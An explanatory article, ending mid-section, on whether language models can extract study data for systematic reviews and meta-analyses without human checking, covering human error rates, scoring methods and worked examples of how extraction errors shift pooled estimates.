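# Can language models extract data from scientific papers for evidence synthesis without human checking?

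## What data extraction is and what a human check adds

In a systematic review, researchers fix a question and a method in advance, try to find all the research that bears on the question, judge how trustworthy each study is, and draw a conclusion from the whole body of work. Often they add a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of separate studies into one figure. Evidence synthesis is the umbrella term for this kind of work, and health policy relies heavily on it. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, write that the World Health Organization used dozens of reviews by Cochrane, an international network of health researchers, as the basis for guidelines, including those on breastfeeding and malaria.

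The steps of a systematic review come in a fairly fixed order. A team writes a protocol, searches the databases, screens every record against set criteria, extracts the key data from each study that qualifies, assesses the quality of those studies and combines their results statistically (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026, *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*). In data extraction, someone copies study details and results from the papers into a structured table. According to Cumpston and colleagues, the process often takes more than two years from the published protocol.

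After extraction, the calculations use the table and no longer the papers. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, define the pooled estimate, the end product of a meta-analysis, as a weighted average:

pooled estimate = (Y₁W₁ + Y₂W₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

Here Y is the effect that one study found and W is that study's weight. In a very common version of the method, the weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, so more precise studies count for more. The extractor therefore has to record both the size of each effect and its uncertainty, and a mistake in either directly affects the sum.

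### One trial in the table

In an invented example, reviewers want to know whether an online sleep course helps adults with insomnia, and one of the trials they include took place in Norway. The researchers randomised 120 people, 60 to the course and 60 to usual care, and measured them with the Insomnia Severity Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 28, with higher scores meaning worse sleep. The paper gives scores at eight weeks and six months. At eight weeks, the average was 10.2 ± 0.7 among the 52 people still in the course group and 13.1 ± 0.6 among the 55 still in usual care. According to a footnote, the figures after ± are standard errors. The review's protocol specifies the eight-week result.

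| Field | Kind of field | Entry | Place in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Descriptive | Norway | Methods |
| Design | Descriptive | Randomised, two parallel groups | Methods |
| People measured at 8 weeks | Statistical outcome data | 52 (course); 55 (usual care) | Flow diagram |
| Mean score at 8 weeks | Statistical outcome data | 10.2; 13.1 | Results table |
| Standard deviation at 8 weeks | Statistical outcome data | 5.05; 4.45 (calculated) | Results table, footnote |
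| Risk of bias from randomisation | Judgement | Low, with a quotation about computer-generated lists and sealed envelopes | Methods |

Extracting the descriptive fields mostly means finding the right sentence. The statistical fields are harder because the paper contains several numbers that look right. An extractor could enter 60 people per group when the analysis included 52 and 55, or take the six-month score by mistake. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, the Handbook's chapter on extraction, ask reviewers to record five elements for every outcome: what it is (insomnia), the instrument and its scale, the metric (such as a score after treatment or a change since the start), how each group's results are summarised (mean and standard deviation) and the timing. Together with the comparison, the population and the type of analysis, these elements identify the exact result a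 number belongs to, which can be called its result identity.

The standard deviations in the table appear nowhere in the paper. The extractor has to calculate them by multiplying each standard error by the square root of the group size. For the course group, this gives 0.7 × √52 = 5.05. Someone who skips the footnote will enter 0.7 as the standard deviation. Cochrane's chapter on effect measures calls this mistake "particularly misleading", and *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson) lists it among the most common statistical errors in published meta-analyses.

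The last row calls for a judgement that can't be copied from the paper. Two competent people can read the same sentence about envelopes and rate the risk differently, so Li and colleagues want the table to include the quotation behind each judgement. They also advise wording the form to require less interpretation. "Did the article report that the participants were masked?" is a better question than "Were participants masked?", because readers can answer only the first from the paper.

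### How a language model fills in the table

Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) show why using a model is attractive in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*. Human reviewers had needed most of 2024 to extract data from 536 papers on simulations of COVID-19. The team ran the same papers through GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 for well under $10 per model. Their set-up is typical enough to illustrate the process, though it lacks one common component, a check of quotations.

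First, software converts the PDF into text the model can process. A PDF stores the look of a page, so columns, table cells and footnotes can be scrambled or lost in conversion, and Cinar and colleagues warn that some of their apparent model errors may be conversion errors. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), a test on physics and chemistry papers, found that conversion to text destroyed 6 of the parameters present in the PDFs, or 6.7%. A better model could not recover them from the converted text. The footnote about standard errors in the sleep trial could easily be lost in the same way.

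Researchers often publish one trial in several papers, sometimes with conflicting figures. Li and colleagues treat the study rather than the paper as the unit of a review. A pipeline that processes one PDF at a time will count two reports of the same trial as two trials unless someone links them.

The next step is the prompt, which serves the same purpose as the instructions on a human extractor's form. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, recommends defining each item precisely. For example, "mean age" is defined as the average in years with its standard deviation, to one decimal place, overall and for each treatment group. A sample prompt in the same slides tells the model to search for explicit information, to write "not reported" if there is none, and to calculate missing numbers where possible. A loose definition can lead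 to a wrong answer that looks right. "Insomnia score" without a time point, for instance, fits both the eight-week and the six-month figure. The instruction to calculate is also risky, because a calculated number can look exactly like a copied one in the table. Li and colleagues prefer to collect data as the paper reports them and convert them in a separate step. They would also add a "cannot tell" option so that the extractor can flag doubt.

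The model then returns its answers in a fixed format that a program can load into a table. For many fields, Cinar and colleagues allowed only answers from a list. They used software to repair stray brackets and commas and, as a last resort, a smaller model that corrected only the formatting. All 536 papers yielded valid output, but valid output can still contain wrong numbers or empty cells. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) includes an example from a cancer trial called IPSOS. When a model extracted a table of subgroup results in one pass, 8 of the 12 rows contained at least one error and 2 were missing. The same model got every row right when a system made it reread the PDF and correct its first attempt, so the failure was partly due to the procedure.

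Many systems add source quotation, in which the model must supply the passage that supports each value, and software may delete any value whose passage it cannot find in the paper. This is a good defence against invented numbers, but it also removes some correct ones. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared the extracted data with the original PDFs for 60 documents and found that the verification stage often removed information the model had correctly identified, because no single continuous passage stated it. Our 5.05 could be deleted for the same reason, since it depends on a table, a footnote and a flow diagram.

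A value can be wrong even when the text behind it is quoted accurately. For example, a model can quote the six-month result word for word when the review needs the result at a different time. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for extracting data from clinical trials. The system attributed 100% of its values to a source, and 91.7% of them were accurate before any person checked them.

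### Who checks the values

Review teams can divide the work in four ways. In double extraction, two people extract the same data independently and then settle their differences. In verification, which takes less work, one person extracts the data and another checks the entries against the paper. In model extraction with human verification, a model extracts the data and a person checks it. In full automation, the values go into the analysis without anyone comparing them with the paper.

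Systems can also have people check only some of the data. Ahuja and colleagues had independent AI agents extract the same cells, then had people review the cells most likely to be wrong, mainly those where the agents disagreed. Reviewing 15.6% of the cells raised accuracy to 95.2%. Extraction of the other 84% or so was fully automated, with no human check.

A person contributes something different in each of these arrangements. Two people working separately will seldom make the same mistake in the same cell, so most mistakes show up as disagreements. Li and colleagues note that these usually come from a plain error that the pair can easily resolve. A verifier starts with a value already in the cell, and may be tempted to accept 0.7 simply because 0.7 appears in the paper. The check is most useful when the verifier knows enough about trials to ask what kind of number it is. Missing values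 are harder to catch, because the verifier has nothing to compare and must search the paper for what the extractor missed.

Cochrane's rules follow this logic. Its list of standards, *Collecting data from included studies*, requires reviewers to use a piloted extraction form and to have at least two people extract outcome data independently. Doing the same for study characteristics is only "highly desirable". Reviewers must also compare the size and direction of the effects in the finished review with those in the original papers. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) explains that reviewers must justify any departure from a mandatory standard and that Cochrane may decline to publish a review if they don't.

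Li and colleagues justify these rules by noting that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect extraction errors, so a mistake the team misses will probably stay in the review. A lone extractor's biases may also influence which data enter the table. Outcome data get the stricter rule because they feed directly into the conclusions. Studies that Tahmasebi and colleagues cite found that people make mistakes, most of them minor, in around 15% of the items they extract.

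The chapter dates from October 2019, before current language models, and Cochrane's log of changes to the Handbook lists no revision since. The chapter could not recommend any tool for automatic extraction and suggested that such tools might first serve as a check on human work. Read literally, the rule on outcome data calls for two people, which excludes both full automation and a model with a single human verifier. Newer policy allows for AI, but the joint position of Cochrane and three other organisations (Flemyng 2025) leaves responsibility for the finished synthesis with its authors.

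### How to score an extraction

Testers measure how well a model extracts data by comparing its output with a reference standard, the set of values they treat as correct. Suppose they test a cautious model on ten values from the sleep trial.

| Value | Reference standard | Model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Norway | Norway | Correct |
| People measured, course | 52 | 52 | Correct |
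| People measured, usual care | 55 | 55 | Correct |
| Mean score, course | 10.2 | 10.2 | Correct |
| Mean score, usual care | 13.1 | 13.1 | Correct |
| Standard deviation, course | 5.05 | Not reported | Omitted |
| Standard deviation, usual care | 4.45 | Not reported | Omitted |
| Serious adverse events | 1 | Not reported | Omitted |
| Number of clinics | Not reported | 1 | Invented |
| Participants' income | Not reported | Not reported | Correctly left out |

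Accuracy is the share of all ten cells that are right, including the one the model correctly left blank: 6 of 10, or 60%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of the values available in the paper that the model extracted correctly: 5 of 8, or 62.5%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of the values the model extracted that are correct: 5 of 6, or 83%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value: 2 × 0.625 × 0.833 / (0.625 + 0.833), or 71%.

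The same output can therefore score anywhere from 60% to 83%. If the model had not made up a value for the number of clinics, its positive predictive value would have been 100%, but its sensitivity would still have been 62.5%. None of the four figures reflects which values are missing. Two of the three missing values are the standard deviations, and this trial cannot enter the meta-analysis in the usual way until somebody supplies them.

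Published scores need the same care, because testers define these terms differently. Cinar and colleagues gave full marks when both the human table and the model left a field empty, and part marks using a formula that depended on the type of field. A model that named two of three correct items on a list scored 67% under the formula for multiple-choice fields. The same reply would score 100% under the free-text formula, which divides the number of shared terms by the length of the shorter answer. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, near-perfect precision meant that the parameters were present in the papers, even if the model got some values wrong. It named eight of ten software packages correctly.

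No single percentage can show whether language models can extract data without human checking, because the answer depends on which data are extracted, how they will be used, and what the model is compared with. A model that always finds a study's country may still confuse standard errors with standard deviations. A few wrong entries are tolerable in a map of where researchers have run sleep trials, but may not be in a pooled estimate behind a treatment guideline. The comparison could be with a flawless table, one person working alone, or two people who extract separately and then resolve their differences.

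## How often human reviewers make extraction errors

Researchers measure how often people make extraction errors either by re-extracting the numbers from the papers behind a published review or by giving papers to volunteers and checking their results against an answer key. Published error rates range from about 15% to 85%, mostly because the studies count different things.

The most commonly quoted error rate is 15% of items. Tahmasebi and colleagues attribute it to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* by Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), a review of six studies, but the figure isn't in that review. The closest match is an experiment by Horton and colleagues, whose extractors got about 14% to 16% of items wrong and left out another 10% to 12%, for a total of around 25%. A 2019 randomised trial did find a rate of 15%, but for double extraction.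 The rate for one person working alone is probably higher.

### Going back to the original papers

*Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) is the largest re-extraction study in medicine. The team checked the side-effect data that 201 systematic reviews had extracted from 10,386 randomised trials. Each trial contributed four numbers to a meta-analysis: the number of people studied and the number who had the side effect, in each of two groups. The team recorded an error when these did not match the trial's paper, its supplements, its registry entry or the drug company's website, unless the reviewers said they had obtained data from the trial's authors. They found errors in the data extracted from 17.0% of the trials.

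Nearly half of the errors were wrong numbers. One meta-analysis listed 482 patients with heart failure in a trial that had reported 68. In the same paper, 482 was the number of patients who had stopped treatment because of toxicity. For another 30% of errors, the team could not work out where the reviewers' number came from, and some of those numbers may be right. In 12.5% of errors, reviewers had entered zero events for trials that never reported the outcome. The rest were mostly trials that reviewers had wrongly included, left out or counted twice, plus a few swapped treatment groups. If only wrong numbers and swapped groups are counted, the error rate falls to 8.7% of trials.

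Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007) re-extracted data from two randomly chosen trials in each of 27 meta-analyses that used the standardised mean difference. This measure divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation so that reviewers can combine trials that used different questionnaires. They counted an error if their result differed from the published one by more than 0.1, which in the sleep trial would be about half a point on the 28-point scale. They found an error in at least one of the two trials in 17 of the 27 meta-analyses (63%). Jones and colleagues (2005) had a statistician check Cochrane reviews and, according to Xu and colleagues, found errors in 20 of 34. Some reviewers had confused standard errors with standard deviations.

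A newer study, *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), repeated more of the review process. Two experienced reviewers redid the full-text screening, extraction and calculations for ten meta-analyses without seeing the published results. In eight of the ten, the pooled estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. After the team investigated each discrepancy and corrected its own mistakes, five still differed by that much. Vague reporting and extraction errors in the original reviews explained most of the remaining differences.

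Extraction errors also occur outside medicine. In *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution*, Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues (2025) re-extracted 5,703 effect sizes from 246 studies of sexual signals in animals, such as bright plumage. They found many discrepancies with the 41 meta-analyses that had used those studies, though most were small.

Recalculating a meta-analysis from the data in a review does not expose extraction errors, because the recalculation uses the same extracted data. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* found that only 1 of 65 P values differed when researchers did this. Finding extraction errors requires checking the data against the original papers.

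### What a second person adds

Of the 201 reviews that Xu and colleagues examined, 83% reported using two extractors. Reviews that reported double extraction or a check had about the same odds of error as the others (odds ratio 0.9, confidence interval 0.3 to 2.5). The interval is too wide to show whether a second person reduces errors, and experiments are more informative.

The best-known study is *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction* by Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues (2006). Its title is misleading because the researchers used "single" extraction to mean verification, which involved two reviewers. *Comparison of single versus double data extraction* by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues explains that four reviewers worked in two pairs on 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. One pair used double extraction and the other used verification. Verification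 produced 21.7% more errors than double extraction and took 36.1% less time. *Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews* cites the result as the increase in errors from relying on one extractor, but the experiment did not test one extractor working alone.

*A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) is a larger study, in which 26 pairs of reviewers each extracted data from six articles using three methods. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues report in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy* that the forms had a median of 121 items per study. They counted any omission or wrong entry as an error, judged against an answer key that two investigators had made. The error rate was 15% for independent double extraction, 16% for ordinary verification and 17% for verification with the Data Abstraction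 Assistant, software that links each entry in the table to its place in the paper. Double extraction took about an hour longer per article than ordinary verification, and its error rate was only one percentage point lower.

In the same trial, before extractors compared their results, the error rate was 21% for less experienced extractors and 19% for those who had written at least three systematic reviews (E, Saldanha and colleagues, *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*). A second person therefore removed about a quarter of the errors.

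In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a somewhat larger reduction in errors, from a higher initial rate. They asked 100 people to extract side effects from randomised trials. All were postgraduate students, according to an earlier version of the paper by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023). Working alone, they made errors in 65% of drug trials and 60% of other trials. After cross-checking, the rates were 45% and 40%. Tang and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider using three extractors.

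These gains are smaller than the usual argument for double extraction implies. If two people each get 20% of items wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 4% of items. A careful discussion should fix nearly all the errors that only one of them made. The pairs in the 2019 trial still got 15% of items wrong, so they must have shared many of their errors, settled disagreements the wrong way, or read the paper differently from the people who wrote the answer key.

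Omissions probably account for much of the error. For outcomes and results, E and colleagues found that people left out 45% of the items and entered only 5% incorrectly. When both members of a pair miss the same result, they have no disagreement to discuss. Typing is a minor source of error. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* gives pooled error rates of 6.57% for taking data from medical records, but only 0.29% for typing data into a database once and 0.14% for typing it twice. Most of the difficulty is in finding the right number and knowing what it means, and a second person may well have the same difficulty.

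### Errors per value, per study and per meta-analysis

| What researchers counted | Study | What made it an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | E and colleagues, people alone | Missing, or different from the answer key | 19–21% |
| Values | *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency*, pairs | Missing, or different from the answer key | 15–17% |
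| Trials | Xu and colleagues | Data did not match the original sources | 17.0% |
| Trials | Tang and colleagues, after cross-checking | An error in the side-effect data | 40–45% |
| Meta-analyses | Gøtzsche and colleagues | Effect off by more than 0.1 in at least one of two trials | 63% |
| Meta-analyses | Xu and colleagues | At least one trial with an error | 66.8% |
| Reviews | Jones and colleagues | Any error the statistician found | 59% |
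| Reviews | Xu and colleagues | At least one meta-analysis with an error | 85.1% |

The table gives three very different error rates from Xu and colleagues, all based on the same set of mistakes. The rates differ because a meta-analysis counts as having an error if any of its trials does, and a review counts if any of its meta-analyses does. The average meta-analysis contained about 12.5 trials. If 17% of trials have errors and the errors fall at random, a meta-analysis of that size has a 90% chance (1 − 0.83^12.5) of containing at least one. The actual share of meta-analyses with errors was 66.8%, partly because many have fewer trials and probably also because errors cluster.

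The share of trials with errors also doesn't tell us the share of individual values that are wrong. With four numbers per trial, an error in 17% of trials could mean that anywhere from about 4% to 17% of the numbers are wrong. A model that gets 10% of values wrong is therefore not necessarily more accurate than people who make errors in 17% of trials. Error rates also depend on how large a difference must be to count as an error. In the 2019 trial, any difference from the answer key counted, while Gøtzsche and colleagues ignored differences below 0.1.

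### How many errors changed a conclusion

Xu and colleagues corrected the data in 288 meta-analyses that had errors and recalculated the results. They excluded meta-analyses with numbers of unknown origin. The pooled effect moved by at least 20% in 37 of the 288 (12.8%) and by at least 50% in 13 (4.5%). It changed direction in 10 (3.5%) and gained or lost statistical significance in 19 (6.6%). In one of the worst cases, the odds ratio for a side effect fell from 3.82 (nearly a fourfold increase in the odds) to 0.93 (no increase).

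These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained errors. Across all 563 meta-analyses, including the 275 without errors, significance changed in 19 (3.4%). Even that may overstate how often conclusions changed. In both examples of a changed direction that Xu and colleagues print, the result was compatible with no effect before and after the correction. However, they had to leave out every meta-analysis with an untraceable number, and nobody knows what those would have shown.

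Small errors can also distort results for side effects, because side effects are often rare. If two people die in one group of 50 and one dies in another group of 50, misreading the two deaths as one cuts the relative risk from 2 to 1. Errors in other kinds of data have mattered less. Every data-handling error that Jones and colleagues found changed a summary result, but none changed a review's conclusions. Pollo and colleagues also found that errors left conclusions unchanged in ecology, though for many of their meta-analyses they had rechecked only a small part of the data. Hamilton and colleagues found one meaningful difference in ten blinded replications and none after the discrepancies had been resolved. With only ten meta-analyses, the true rate could still be as high as 28%.

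The most alarming result comes from Ford and colleagues, who redid 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Statistical significance reversed in four of them, according to Hamilton and colleagues. Ford's team found 80 extraction errors, but the original reviewers had also missed 22 trials and included 35 that they should have excluded, so the reversals can't be attributed to extraction errors alone. Extraction errors by themselves probably reverse the significance of a few per cent of meta-analyses, with a greater risk for rare outcomes.

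### When the answer key is wrong

Testers usually score language models against data that people extracted, so all of these human errors can end up in the reference standard. When a model is about as accurate as the standard, its score mostly measures how closely it matches the people who extracted the data. Suppose 50 of a standard's 1,000 values are wrong. A perfect model will score 95%. A model that makes the same 50 mistakes will score 100%, while an equally accurate model that makes 50 mistakes on other values will score 90%.

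An error rate of 5% is not pessimistic. Xu and colleagues double-checked the work of their own four extractors, who were methodologists studying extraction errors, and found error rates between 0.5% and 5.4%. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* describes a test of a language-model tool against a seemingly strong standard (double extraction by trained people, with an expert to settle disagreements), but reports that errors remained in the human-extracted data. For data sharing, the team corrected about a third of the labels it audited, largely because people had understood the definition differently.

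Some data extraction tasks may have no single right answer. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* compared three reviews that covered the same eight trials of hip surgery. According to Mathes and colleagues, the researchers treated their own review as correct and found deviations of 8% to 42% in the other two. The largest deviations arose because reviewers selected different data, which is not necessarily a mistake. In a study by Tendal and colleagues, experienced methodologists working from the same trials agreed on the standardised mean difference to within 0.1 only 61% of the time.

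Papers about extraction errors also report figures inconsistently. Mathes and colleagues say that Jones's team included 42 reviews in their text, but give the number as 34 in their table. Hamilton and colleagues report Ford's four reversals as four of 16 meta-analyses, while *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research* reports them as four of eight. If a model were tested on this literature, its correct answers could be marked wrong.

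The usual remedy is blinded adjudication. Where the model's answer differs from the human table, another person reads the paper and decides which is correct, without knowing which came from the model. In the example above, the adjudicator would find the perfect model correct in all 50 disagreements, raising its score from 95% to 100%.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a plan to use this method to test Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model released in February 2026. One team will extract data from 100 trials by hand, and a second person will verify the entries. In the other team, the model will extract the data and a person will verify it. A senior researcher will then judge the values on which the teams differ. To keep the judging blind, the verifier will delete remarks that could reveal which team produced a value, such as a model's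 explanation that it supplied a median because the paper had no mean.

The weakness is that nobody will check the values on which the teams agree. Suppose a person and a model each get 50 of 1,000 values wrong, and in 20 cells they make the same mistake. They will disagree on 60 cells, and the adjudicator will find 30 errors on each side. Both will appear to be 97% accurate when they are actually 95% accurate. The comparison between them is still fair, because both have the same number of hidden errors, but the measured error rate is too low. Shared mistakes are also likely to involve the passages that are easiest to misread. In the sleep trial, a hurried person and a model could both wrongly enter 0.7 as the standard deviation.

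Testers can estimate how many errors are hidden among the agreed values by also adjudicating a random sample of them. In this example, checking 200 of the 940 agreed values would find about four of the 20 hidden errors. Testers should also state the denominator for accuracy, because the protocol calculates it only among the disputed values, where the person and the model in the example would each score 50%.

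Adjudicators make mistakes as well. If one person makes the final decisions, that person's misreadings are treated as correct. If the blinding fails, a sceptic may judge the model's answers more harshly, or an enthusiast more leniently.

### Is it enough to match people?

Human reviewers get 15% to 20% of items wrong, and journals publish their reviews anyway. One could therefore argue that a model that does no worse should be acceptable without a human check. The argument has some force, because human reviewers have never delivered flawless tables either.

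The error rate a model has to beat depends on which people it is compared with. In the 2019 trial, a model with an 18% error rate would have made fewer errors than the average person working alone but more than the average pair under any of the three methods. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data, so the pair is the relevant comparison for its reviews. The standard is lower for a team that would otherwise have used one person. The model and the people also have to be tested on the same papers and scored against the same answer key. The 2025 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* of AI extraction with a human checker and the tests of otto-SR, a fully automated review system, used different human comparisons, so "as good as people" means something different in each.

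Two extraction methods with the same error rate can also do different amounts of harm. The protocol for the Claude test sorts errors into inconsequential, minor and major, where major errors are those that would lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrected them. Fifty rounding errors lower an accuracy score as much as fifty errors like the 482 heart failures. When people working alone made mistakes on outcomes, they mostly left something out, and a blank cell at least gives a colleague a reason to look. A model that filled those cells with plausible wrong numbers could have the same error rate and do more harm, because the numbers would go straight into the calculation.

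When Xu and colleagues corrected extraction errors made by different people in different reviews, 151 pooled effects became smaller and 137 became larger, so the errors had no strong overall direction. A single model using one prompt, however, could misread every trial in a review the same way, for example by always taking the last time point. A second run of the same model might repeat those errors, making them harder to spot than errors on which two people disagree.

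## How a wrong value changes a pooled result

Extraction errors affect a review's conclusions through the formula that combines the trials. A wrong number may barely change the pooled result or largely determine it.

When every trial uses the same scale, reviewers usually pool the mean difference. Each trial supplies six numbers: a mean, a standard deviation and a number of people for each of its two arms. For trial i, the calculation is:

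MDᵢ = M₁ᵢ − M₂ᵢ

SEᵢ² = SD₁ᵢ²/n₁ᵢ + SD₂ᵢ²/n₂ᵢ

Wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Pooled mean difference = Σ(Wᵢ × MDᵢ) / ΣWᵢ

Standard error of the pooled mean difference = 1/√ΣWᵢ

M₁ and M₂ are the mean scores in the two arms, SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. MD is the difference between the means, and SE is the standard error of that difference. W is the trial's weight, and Σ means the sum over all the trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the pooled estimate to 1.96 above it. The method is called inverse-variance because the square of a standard error is a variance.

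A trial's weight is calculated from the square of its standard deviation, so entering a standard deviation ten times too small makes the weight 100 times too large. The pooled estimate depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, and the width of its confidence interval depends on their total.

### Two wrong values out of thirty

Suppose five trials each have 100 people per arm and a standard deviation of 10. Four find no difference between the arms, and the fifth finds a difference of 2 points. The fifth paper reports standard errors, which are 10/√100 = 1 in each arm, and an extractor enters them as standard deviations.

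| | Trials 1 to 4, each | Trial 5, correct | Trial 5, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation entered | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| SE² | 100/100 + 100/100 = 2 | 2 | 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |

With the correct data, the weights add up to 2.5 and the pooled estimate is (0.5 × 2)/2.5 = 0.40. Its standard error is 1/√2.5 = 0.63, so the interval runs from −0.84 to 1.64 and the trials show no clear difference.

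With the wrong data, the weights add up to 52 and the pooled estimate is (50 × 2)/52 = 1.92. Its standard error is 1/√52 = 0.14, and the interval runs from 1.65 to 2.19. The fifth trial now has 96% of the weight, so the pooled result is mostly that trial's own result, with an interval that is far too narrow. This happens even though 28 of the 30 values in the table (93%) are right.

This calculation is a fixed-effect analysis, whose interval assumes that all the trials estimate the same true effect. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary from trial to trial. It estimates the variance of the true effects, called τ² (tau squared), and adds it to every trial's own variance. The oldest common method, by DerSimonian and Laird, starts from Q, the weighted sum of the squared distances between the trials' results and the fixed-effect estimate:

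Q = 4 × 0.5 × (0 − 1.92)² + 50 × (2 − 1.92)² = 7.69

If only chance separated the trials, Q would average 4, one less than the number of trials. The method converts the excess into τ²:

τ² = (Q − 4) / (ΣW − ΣW²/ΣW) = 3.69 / (52 − 2501/52) = 0.95

The variance of each of the first four trials rises from 2 to 2.95, and that of the fifth from 0.02 to 0.97. The new weights are 0.34 for each of the first four and 1.04 for the fifth, which cuts the fifth trial's share of the total weight from 96% to 43%. The pooled estimate becomes 0.87, with an interval from −0.40 to 2.13. Restricted maximum likelihood, now the default method in Cochrane's software, also gives 0.87. The interval is no longer falsely narrow, but the estimate is still more than twice what it should be.

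The usual warning signs are weak here. I², the percentage of the variation between results that chance does not explain, rises from 0% to 48%, which Deeks and colleagues class as possibly moderate. The test for heterogeneity gives a P value of 0.104, just above even the lenient cut-off of 0.10. Kanellopoulou and colleagues recommend rechecking the trial with the most weight against its paper, which is a better safeguard and would reveal the mistake in this example.

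### Why the same slip inflates a standardised difference

A standardised mean difference (SMD) has the standard deviation as its denominator. If an extractor enters the standard error instead, which is smaller by a factor of √n (n being the group size), the result is:

MD / (SD/√n) = √n × MD/SD

With 100 people per arm, the SMD is ten times too large, so the fifth trial's result rises from 0.2 to 2.0. In the sleep trial, which had just over 50 people per arm, the SMD would rise from 0.61 to 4.46.

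Kadlec, Sainani and Nimphius (2022), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe a case from research on strength training. People in one study could squat 123 kg before a training programme and 148 kg after it. A meta-analysis divided the gain by the standard error of 1.7 kg and reported an improvement of 14.1 standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation of 7.7 kg instead gives 3.1. Kadlec and colleagues found at least one such error in 9 of 20 highly cited meta-analyses in the field. Five of the other 11 could not be checked because they did not report individual effect sizes, so the rate among those that could be checked was 9 in 15. The true rate may be higher, because the team checked only the largest effects.

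With the mean difference, the error left the trial's result correct but greatly increased its weight. With the SMD, the error makes the result wrong and reduces the weight by about a third, because larger SMDs have larger variances. Pooling the five trials with a fixed-effect model now gives just under 0.3 instead of 0.04. A random-effects model raises the estimate further, to about 0.4, because it weights the trials more equally. Checking only the most heavily weighted trial would miss the error, although an I² above 95% should alert anyone who looks at it.

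Mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation is harder to notice in small trials. Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, rechecked a well-known meta-analysis of recreational football and aerobic fitness. Nine of the 16 effects comparing football with no exercise used standard errors as standard deviations. Correcting them cut the pooled SMD from 1.43 (0.79 to 2.07) to 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71). Only three of the effects were suspiciously large, at around 3. At the median sample size of 15, this mistake multiplies an effect by √15, or about 3.9, so it could turn a true effect of 0.4 into a believable 1.5.

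In the same meta-analysis, four of six comparisons between football and running contained the mix-up. Correcting it reduced the pooled effect from 0.68 to 0.29, which was still statistically significant. The effect stopped being significant only after Sandercock also removed two trials that looked like duplicates.

### Other errors in the same five trials

The next table puts other mistakes into the five-trial example, using the mean difference and the fixed-effect model.

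| Error | Values right | Pooled estimate (95% interval) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 0.40 (−0.84 to 1.64) | |
| Standard error as standard deviation, trial 5 | 28 of 30 | 1.92 (1.65 to 2.19) | Biases the estimate and narrows the interval |
| Standard error as standard deviation, all trials | 20 of 30 | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.52) | Narrows the interval |
| Arms swapped, trial 5 | 28 of 30 | −0.40 (−1.64 to 0.84) | Biases the estimate |
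| Wrong time point, trial 5, with a difference of 1 | 28 of 30 | 0.20 (−1.04 to 1.44) | Biases the estimate |
| Trial 5 omitted | 24 of 30 | 0.00 (−1.39 to 1.39) | Widens the interval and may bias the estimate |
| One of trials 1 to 4 omitted | 24 of 30 | 0.50 (−0.89 to 1.89) | Widens the interval and may bias the estimate |
| Trial 5 entered twice | 30 of 30 | 0.67 (−0.46 to 1.80) | Narrows the interval and may bias the estimate |

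The third row has the most wrong values, but its estimate is exactly right because every weight is 100 times too large and the trials keep their equal shares. The interval is a tenth of its proper width, so a review that found no clear effect would now report a small but definite one. A random-effects model would widen the interval again, to −0.38 to 1.18, because the trials' results differ by more than chance could explain if each trial were as precise as it seems.

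Swapping the arms reverses the sign of a trial's result without changing its weight. The pooled estimate moves by twice the trial's effect times its share of the weight, here 2 × 2 × 20% = 0.8. The interval keeps its width, so the result doesn't look odd. If all five trials had found a difference of 2, swapping the arms of one trial would have changed the pooled result from 2.00 (0.76 to 3.24) to 1.20 (−0.04 to 2.44), which is no longer statistically significant.

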